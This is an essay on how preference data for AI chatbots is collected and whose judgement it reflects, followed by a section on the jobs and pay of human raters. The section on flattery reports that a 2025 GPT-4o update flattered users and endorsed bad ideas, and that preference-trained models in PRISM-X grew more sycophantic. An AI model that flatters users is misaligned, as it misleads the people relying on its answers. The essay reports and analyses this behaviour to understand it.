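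Even with a perfect sample of raters, a single score can't reflect the preferences of users who disagree. A 55% preference for the casual reply gives it a score 0.20 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula, so training pushes the policy towards it for everyone, including the 70% of older users who would rather have something else. Lambert traces the single score to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that one number can represent preferences that obey certain rules. People's preferences break those rules because they change over time and depend on how a question is worded. Combining several people's preferences is harder still. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can do it while meeting a few basic standards of fairness, so whoever trains the model has to choose which standard to give up.

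### What users notice and judge models miss

People often correct a chatbot while using it, without being asked for a rating. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether these corrections help a model improve an answer. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, such as programming and mathematics problems, and had a model plant four kinds of error, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Another model then revised each faulty answer, either without help or with a comment explaining the error. The team repeated this with 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

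| Model revising the answer | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 26% | 53% |

Even a comment with no detail beyond "something is wrong" raised Qwen's rate on a sample of the planted errors to about 60%, so a thumbs-down without an explanation provides some information.

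A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions and could declare a tie. It should always have chosen the revision with feedback when only that one had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it did so 55% of the time on planted errors and 34% on real complaints. It did better on Qwen's planted errors (81%), which were easier for it to spot. As in Krumdick's tests, models judged less well when they couldn't solve the problem themselves, so a developer who uses a judge model to decide whether user feedback is worth having may wrongly conclude that it isn't.

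The evidence is weaker for real users than for planted errors. The model that planted each error also wrote the feedback about it, so that feedback was always right. For real complaints, a revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. The automatic check for success also agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24). The team removed feedback that applied to only one person, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The study is therefore mostly about correctness, even though the vegan request is the clearest example of something no judge model could have worked out from the prompt.

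Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, came closer to measuring taste. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. Then they had models from four families write answers for each level. In answers meant to get more votes, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Among the collected answers, those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more.

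Judge models were also bad at predicting how real answers to the same question would rank by votes. Their average correlations with the actual vote order ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. A simple predictor that used scores for logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36.

The same project contains evidence against the idea that people dislike the way models write. When 100 annotators compared ordinary AI answers with real ones from the sites, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. Votes depend on who happens to see an answer and how early it appears, and the team treats them as signs of engagement rather than direct measurements of preference. Someone comparing two answers for a researcher may also reward thoroughness that they would scroll past at home. So a judge model can fail to predict votes and still predict fairly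 well what people choose when asked. A company has to decide whether to train for votes or for those choices, and training for votes risks rewarding outrage, which also attracts votes.

### What differs between people

Most preference datasets include little information about the people whose preferences they record. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave, then chose their own topics and rated answers from up to four models at a time. They received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

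The models' rankings changed with the group and the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Anthropic's Claude 2 did well when people could ask about anything but badly on controversial subjects. Some of these shifts may be chance, because the order of the top ten models also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. But people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists.

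Kirk's team then asked what would happen if one group picked a model for everybody. In the American data, samples of 100 men tended to pick models that the population liked less than those picked by representative samples of the same size. Samples of 100 white people picked models that did better on average across the population but worse for people who weren't white, so a good average can hide worse results for a minority. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the comparisons it appeared in.

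A broad sample of raters helps little if the answers they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, people in the first group cannot express their preference by choosing among them.

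A team from Meta surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their opinions varied widely within every country. The answers that 21 models wrote in English fell in a much narrower range, which covered only 41% of the participants. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

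Models trained to favour particular values did so barely more often than before when the training used ordinary sets of answers. With the varied sets, they beat the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. A judge model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but not that people liked the trained models. Zhang and Milli's team used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that a single label would hide.

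People's differences can also be overstated. Two years after PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of its participants to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's earlier ratings pooled together, and another had also learned a separate profile for each participant. Participants chose the personalised model's first answer as their favourite 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5% and the original Llama model's 22.0%. Most of the gain over Llama came from preferences that people shared. The pooled model may also have personalised a little, if people came back with the same topics and it had learned what people who ask about those topics tend to like.

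### Can a model play the part of the public?

Many researchers use a model to simulate participants because recruiting hundreds of people in 52 countries is slow. Kirk, Liu and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant, giving it the person's demographic details, values and written wishes for AI. In one version it read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models, and in the other it held its own conversations before ranking them.

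The simulation worked overall. Its estimates of the models' popularity correlated with the human results at 0.98 or higher, though this is an easy test with only four models. The simulated users also favoured longer and more sycophantic answers about as much as people did, but they were poor at predicting what any one person would choose. The table uses Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 is the average for random rankings.

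| Who ranked the models | Agreement with the person's ranking | Picked the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The same person, using separate ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

The last row shows that people are inconsistent too, so no simulation could be expected to score close to 1.

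GPT-4o's simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones. They talked about universal basic income and work–life balance, while real users also brought up abortion, immigration and events more recent than GPT-4o's training data. The gap was widest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real users varied most and their simulated versions hardly varied. The simulated users were polite and wordy, and they flattered the chatbot, which real users almost never did.

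Simulated raters can rank replies correctly and still mislead by hiding disagreement. Suppose 60% of a group prefers a formal reply, and a model simulates each member by choosing the reply that the group most likely prefers. Every simulated member picks the formal reply. The company learns which reply is more popular but wrongly concludes that nobody wants the other one.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk's team points to newer methods that train simulators on real behaviour, so these results don't show the limits of simulation. For now, simulated users look good enough for a first comparison of several versions of a model, but they are a poor guide to how large a minority is or what people will want to talk about next month.

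### When people approve of flattery

The strongest argument against relying on ordinary users comes from an update OpenAI made to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May, the company said the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

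OpenAI had tested the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have shown who was right, and it chose to trust the users.

The fault lay more with the thumbs-up as a measure than with the people who clicked it. The testers noticed a change in the model's manner without drawing on medicine or law, and ordinary users noticed it too once they had the new version, and posted examples of its absurd praise. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer when it arrived. Somebody who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after putting their savings into it. A company can't use a button under each reply to collect that person's considered judgement, which is what they would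 say once they knew the result and what a franker answer would have told them.

*PRISM-X* found the same tendency on a smaller scale. A judge model scored the two models trained on preferences 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the others, on a ten-point scale. After allowing for length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, so the increase corresponded to about 1.1 rating points. The trained models also scored 0.46 points higher for specificity, and each of those points went with a rating 4.88 points higher, so that increase corresponded to about 2.2 rating points. On this rough calculation, people rewarded the added specificity about twice as much as the added flattery, but training on their ratings increased both. The experiment didn't follow participants for long enough to see whether the flattery did them any harm.

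Asking people in advance what they want may get closer to their considered judgement. When the researchers showed participants their own 2023 instructions for AI, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though most now used chatbots far more. People readily agree with their own words, so this doesn't prove that their values are stable. But it suggests that a company should collect people's rules as well as their reactions, and look closely at any training run where the two conflict.

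### Who writes the principles?

When models supply the labels, a small staff usually writes the rules the models apply. The public can at least read and debate those rules, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, but being able to read them doesn't in itself give people a say in what they are.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried letting the public write one. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The software sorted them into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

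$$\text{consensus}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group 1})\times P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group 2})$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.59 and fails, even if the first group is three times as large, so that 88.5% of all participants agree. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process amounts to majority rule. But the scoring protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes.

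About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often said what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

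Huang's team acknowledges that it made many of the decisions itself. It excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, cut 1,127 proposals to 275, merged similar ones, and set the threshold so that the result would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's constitution. It also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where a choice of values has the most effect.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. A model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and agreed with people about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes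 to the Model Spec and, after an internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

A review is reasonable because participants judged each reply separately. Someone could approve of erotica without thinking about children using the same product, and nobody ranking four replies would see a risk of mass political manipulation. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also says it is less likely to adopt a change to a rule that ranks higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others.

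A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 of these prompts. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. The team also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and admits that it often reflects the dominant views. When 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, scores based on the criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

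OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such public input as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". So far it has been closer to consultation than control. In both companies' projects, staff or researchers chose the participants and the method, and at OpenAI they also chose the prompts and made the final decisions. A company can reasonably keep the final say on safety and on what its model is able to do, but it has a much weaker claim to expertise in how a chatbot should talk about God or grief. On such questions, it could show a representative sample of the public the trade-offs, give them time for discussion, let them decide the default, and publish its reasons whenever it overrules them.

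## What has happened to the jobs and pay of human raters?

AI developers publish little about how they divide rating between people and models, so claims that models have replaced generalist raters often rely on layoffs as evidence. Several companies cut generalists in 2025, and some said they wanted specialists instead. But companies also let raters go when a project ends, a customer leaves or someone cheaper is available, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

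### The cuts

On the night of Thursday 11 September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI asked the people who train its chatbot, Grok, to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning. More than 200 did. On Friday night, xAI laid off at least 500 people by email, saying it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, they made up a third of its data team of about 1,500. The generalists' work had included annotating videos and writing assignments.

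xAI then promised on X to increase its specialist team tenfold. When Reuters asked about the layoffs, the company pointed to that post, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports. The data team had grown by about 700 since February, so even after losing 500 people it was larger than it had been seven months earlier.

In June 2026 xAI paused its hiring of specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a push since January to recruit accountants, scientists and even comedians. According to Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, Bloomberg's sources didn't expect the pause to be permanent and blamed it on a human resources department that had more applicants than it could handle. xAI had also made further layoffs in early March, both inside and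 outside the training organisation. Days after the pause, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the data team still included hundreds of experts. The September post didn't say how many specialists xAI started with, so nobody outside the company can tell whether their number ever grew tenfold.

Scale AI, which had supplied raters for InstructGPT, made its largest cuts in July 2025, a month after Meta invested $14.3 billion in it. It laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive cited changes in demand and admitted that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly", a line Field quotes in *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. But Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, adds that Scale had reportedly been losing customers since the deal.

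Later that year, Scale closed a team in Dallas that did generalist work such as improving chatbots' writing. A spokesperson attributed the closure to "an industry shift toward higher skill, expert data work", and news reports treated it as evidence of a wider trend. The team had just over a dozen members, according to Telecomlive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. *Scale AI Cuts Generalist AI Team in Dallas* reports that Scale called the team a small experimental programme and invited its members to join Outlier, its platform for gig workers.

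Google hires many of its raters through contractors. Wired reported in September 2025 that one contractor, GlobalLogic, had laid off more than 200 raters the month before, during a dispute over pay and conditions. These raters did the kind of work that models now do most easily. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces one GlobalLogic worker's account of her job. She reads a prompt and two answers, picks the answer that better fits the guidelines, and marks any violations.

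In November 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had employed some 5,000 people at its peak. It offered workers places on a very similar project called Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. In the offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher cap on hours. One worker who accepted said the job was the same "but for $5 less an hour", according to Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*. Someone who worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova to earn as much.

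These cuts from the second half of 2025 add up to roughly 1,400 people, not counting Musen, where most workers could stay on for less money. Some of the 200 employees Scale cut were probably not raters. The total is small for an industry where one project could employ 5,000 people.

### What companies hire specialists to do

Josh Dzieza's investigation *You Could Be Next*, published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, gives the fullest account of why companies began paying for expertise. Chatbots trained on raters' grades had become very good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was an exception because it had verifiable rewards, a clear test that few other jobs offer. Developers therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to the extracts in beSpacific's *Laid-off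 lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, until AI automated much of that work. She applied to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. To get the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined a few hundred people who were inventing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a long list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers never told her whose model she was training, only that it belonged to "the client".

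She enjoyed the work and it paid well, but two days after she started, the project stopped without warning. A few days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer reached her on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. This time she assessed whether a chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone in real conversations, many of which seemed to be with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese translation of the investigation, includes both episodes.

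Katya's second job was the kind of work generalist raters have always done, and it didn't require a journalist's skills. So a company known for placing professionals was still selling ordinary rating while its rivals were cutting generalists.

"Specialist" has also become a broad term. The job advertisements that Dzieza collected are for chefs, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, and one is for an expert in "North American early to mid-teen humor". Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work AI companies want from trainers as essentially editorial, such as judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. The early raters made the same judgements about Reddit summaries. Some of the apparent move from generalists to specialists may therefore be a change in whom companies hire for similar work, at a time when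 many well-qualified people need money.

Raters at the top of the market have scarcer skills. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students on composition and with former investment bankers on entry-level banking tasks.

### Rates of pay

Most pay figures come from companies that sell raters' labour or advertise their jobs. HireArt (2025), a staffing firm, compiled its AI trainer report from more than 150 sources, including a survey of workers, public job postings and its own records. It found that entry-level generalists in the United States earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, according to Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*. *Could you be an AI data trainer?* gives a range of $70 to $180 an hour for specialists in medicine, law and finance, but only $50 to $70 for lawyers at the "expert" level. The higher range presumably describes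 people with more experience or better qualifications.

By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is based on 3,988 roles with a stated hourly rate that were open on 4 December 2026. AITraining.jobs is a commercial job board that can earn a commission when a reader signs up with a platform.

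| Work | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level generalist, US | 12.50–15.50 | Staffing firm's estimate, 2025 (HireArt) |
| Language work | 24.87–27.56 | Staffing firm's estimate, February 2025 (HireArt) |
| Programming | 50.25–64.97 | Staffing firm's estimate, February 2025 (HireArt) |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | 90 | Typical advertised rate, December 2026 (AITraining.jobs) |
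| Medicine, law and finance | 70–180 | Staffing firm's estimate, 2025 (HireArt) |
| Condensed matter physics | 170 | Advertised rate, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |
| Civil rights law | up to 400 | Highest advertised rate, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |

Skill clearly raises pay, but pay also depends on the platform. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. These roles may differ in difficulty, since the category ranges from checking invoices to reviewing surgical advice. Even so, a lawyer on a low-paying platform can earn less than a programmer, or even a good generalist, on another.

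The rate of up to $400 an hour offered to attorneys is also far from typical. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* cites data from Deel, a payroll and hiring company, showing that 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour for annotation and only 6% earned more than $100. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026, with the top tenth earning $100 or more. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

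### What reaches the worker

An advertised rate covers only the hours the company pays for. For example, a lawyer who got three hours of work at $400 an hour, after five unpaid hours of interviews, training and waiting for tasks, would earn $1,200 in eight hours, or $150 an hour. That is still a high rate, but if the project then closed and the next one took a month to appear, the lawyer would have made only $1,200 from rating in about a month.

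Mercor's own figures suggest that many people get only a few hours of work a week. It was paying out over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and Dzieza reports that around 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. If it pays that much seven days a week, the average is about $350 a week per person, which is far less than the headline rates imply and equals about 11 hours at $31 an hour. The two figures are some months apart, and individual earnings vary widely, since many of these people have other jobs.

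The best evidence on generalists' earnings in the United States comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid for that time. For a worker on the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would bring the real rate down to

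$$\frac{15\times 29}{29+8}\approx \$11.76$$

A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The union and the advocacy group behind the survey want better conditions for these workers, and 160 people can't represent the whole industry, particularly if those with grievances were more likely to answer. But the median pay of $15 is at the top of the range for entry-level generalists given by HireArt, a staffing firm with no obvious reason to understate pay.

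In the same survey, more than half of the workers whose employers set an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said their employers regularly gave them tasks for which they had too little training. In May 2023, a worker for another contractor, Appen, had warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". Developers who compare a model with raters working under these conditions may greatly underestimate how well people can do the task.

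In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a rater called John said that his earnings had fallen below the national minimum wage and that he once spent two unpaid hours preparing for a project that never happened.

Specialists earn more, but their jobs are hardly more secure. Longreads quotes a screenwriter named Fowler, who was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Her access could disappear while she was typing a rubric. Mercor replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage of Dzieza's investigation, in which managers announce new tasks at seven in the evening. One worker asks how long the tasks will last, and another adds, "I'd like to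 know whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answers, so the workers swap advice on staying awake. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found the same mix of rates above $150 an hour and jobs that can end at any time.

This insecurity comes partly from the work itself. Companies need preference raters for as long as the model being trained keeps changing, but a rubric writer can finish the rubrics for one subject, and the company then needs a different professional for the next.

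### How much generalist work remains

Nobody has published a count of generalist raters or a total for what developers spend on them. The available figures suggest a large market. At the November 2025 rate, Mercor's payouts would total about $550 million a year. Sacra estimates that Scale AI's annualised revenue had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, when much of its business still came from large pools of generalists. These figures shouldn't be added together, because revenue includes the vendor's profit and payouts don't.

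Overall demand for human raters has grown. Deel reports that AI trainer roles grew 283% in a year among companies that use its services. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. Neither figure separates generalists from specialists.

PYMNTS also reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, where several of the studies above recruited. The share of experts on a platform can grow even as the number of generalists rises. If a platform goes from 900 generalists and 100 experts to 1,400 generalists and 600 experts, the experts' share triples to 30%, but the platform also gains 500 generalists. Prolific's other 70% also take part in academic surveys, so they aren't all rating models.

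Some of the newer work for untrained people involves no rating. One listing on AITraining.jobs' *Record Videos at Home for AI* offers $70 to anyone in 18 countries who will film a set of short videos at home with an iPhone and a television. The listing doesn't mention robots, but companies that build household robots need footage of people doing household tasks, and AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* now includes robotics data among its 12 kinds of work. A model that can pick the clearer of two descriptions of folding a towel still can't easily supply footage of someone folding one.

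Filming could become a large source of work, but one $70 task and a job-board category are weak evidence that it already is. The work also seems likely to pay people more for their hands, homes and time than for their judgement, so even rapid growth wouldn't show that developers still need ordinary people as raters.

### Do the cuts show that models have taken over?

Some analysts think automation has reduced the number of jobs for general raters. Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* cites xAI's layoffs as an example of how quickly a team of general annotators can shrink once models and software automate the easy work. That inference is reasonable, because xAI and Scale both described their cuts as a move away from generalists, and models could by then label ordinary preference pairs for about a cent each. The most direct evidence is Wired's report that internal documents appeared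 to show GlobalLogic using its raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically.

Scale gave a slightly different explanation for the Dallas cut, saying that generalist tasks are in less demand as chatbots improve. A chatbot that already writes decent emails has little left to learn from a generalist's ratings of them, whether the rater is a person or a model. The rating may have stopped because it was no longer needed.

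Dzieza's account of the industry supports this. Developers moved money from grading answers to writing criteria because grades had stopped making their models more reliable. Verifiable rewards had already reduced the need for raters in programming. A judge model applies the criteria, so models still replace some human judgement, but generalists often couldn't have done this job well.

Musen is the hardest case to explain by automation. If a model could have done the work adequately for a cent, Meta had little reason to pay people $16 an hour to continue it. This looks more like ordinary wage-cutting. If demand for raters had collapsed, Mercor would probably have cut both pay and hours, but it cut pay and promised more hours, as one would expect if more people were competing for the work. That also fits the wider job market. The recruitment platform Handshake found in August 2025 that job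 postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while each listing received 26% more applications. However, Nova is only one project, and the promised hours may not arrive.

Companies can also save money by moving the work overseas or to outside firms. According to HireArt's February 2025 survey, generalists are easier to hire overseas than specialists. On the rate card, the lowest median that any platform advertised for law, medicine and finance, across all countries, was $12 an hour, less than even US generalists typically cost. xAI's website listed tutor jobs at $45 to $100 an hour, several times the going rate for a generalist, and Bloomberg Law notes that xAI's rivals mostly hire through outside firms. xAI could therefore have cut its costs sharply by sending the same work to a vendor. No report says that it did, but a count of its own staff wouldn't show whether it had.

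Scale's loss of customers is a strong rival explanation for the job cuts there. Laboratories give labelling firms their safety data and answers from unreleased models, and few would want a company that Meta half owns to see them. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, and that OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale soon after the Meta deal. Much of that work presumably went to Scale's competitors, which would mean that Scale's raters lost their jobs to other raters.

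xAI was also in turmoil for reasons unrelated to rating. It had lost its chief financial officer shortly before the September layoffs. In March 2026, after the merger with SpaceX, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, as Fortune (2026) reports. Four cofounders left in about two months. A company in that state may cut staff and freeze hiring without having learned anything about the value of raters. The pause in hiring specialists deserves the same caution. It would be just as hasty to conclude from it that models no longer need experts.

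| Explanation | What the records should show | Case that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Models took over the rating | As many judgements as before or more, with a rising share from models | Perhaps GlobalLogic |
| Developers wanted criteria and tests instead | Fewer comparisons, more spending on rubrics and problems | The industry in general, by Dzieza's account |
| Cheaper people did the work | As many human hours, at lower pay or in another country | Musen and Nova |
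| The vendor lost customers | More work at rival vendors | Scale AI in July 2025 |
| The project ended | Similar projects starting soon afterwards | Katya's and Fowler's projects |
| The company was cutting costs or reorganising | Cuts in unrelated departments too | xAI in March 2026 |

The same layoff can have more than one explanation, and headcount alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose a laboratory buys 100,000 comparisons a month from a team of generalists, then halves both the order and the team. It might now be getting another million comparisons a month from a judge model, it might have decided that 50,000 are enough, or it might be buying the other 50,000 from raters in Nairobi.

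Most of the question could be settled by knowing how many judgements each laboratory uses in training each month, how many of these come from people, and what it pays those people in each country. The laboratories have all of this in their training logs and invoices, and vendors' records could fill some of the gaps. If generalist hours at Scale's competitors rose in late 2025 by about as much as they fell at Scale, its loss of customers would explain its cuts. A fall in hours everywhere, including on the cheapest platforms, would make automation or a change in what developers need a much more likely explanation.

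Even then, a drop in the hours people spend rating wouldn't show that the models judge well. A laboratory might replace its raters with a worse judge because it is cheaper, or because users take months to complain about a model that flatters them. To find out whether the change had made its model worse, the laboratory would have to train the same model twice, with and without fresh labels from generalists, and have people who took no part in the training compare the results.
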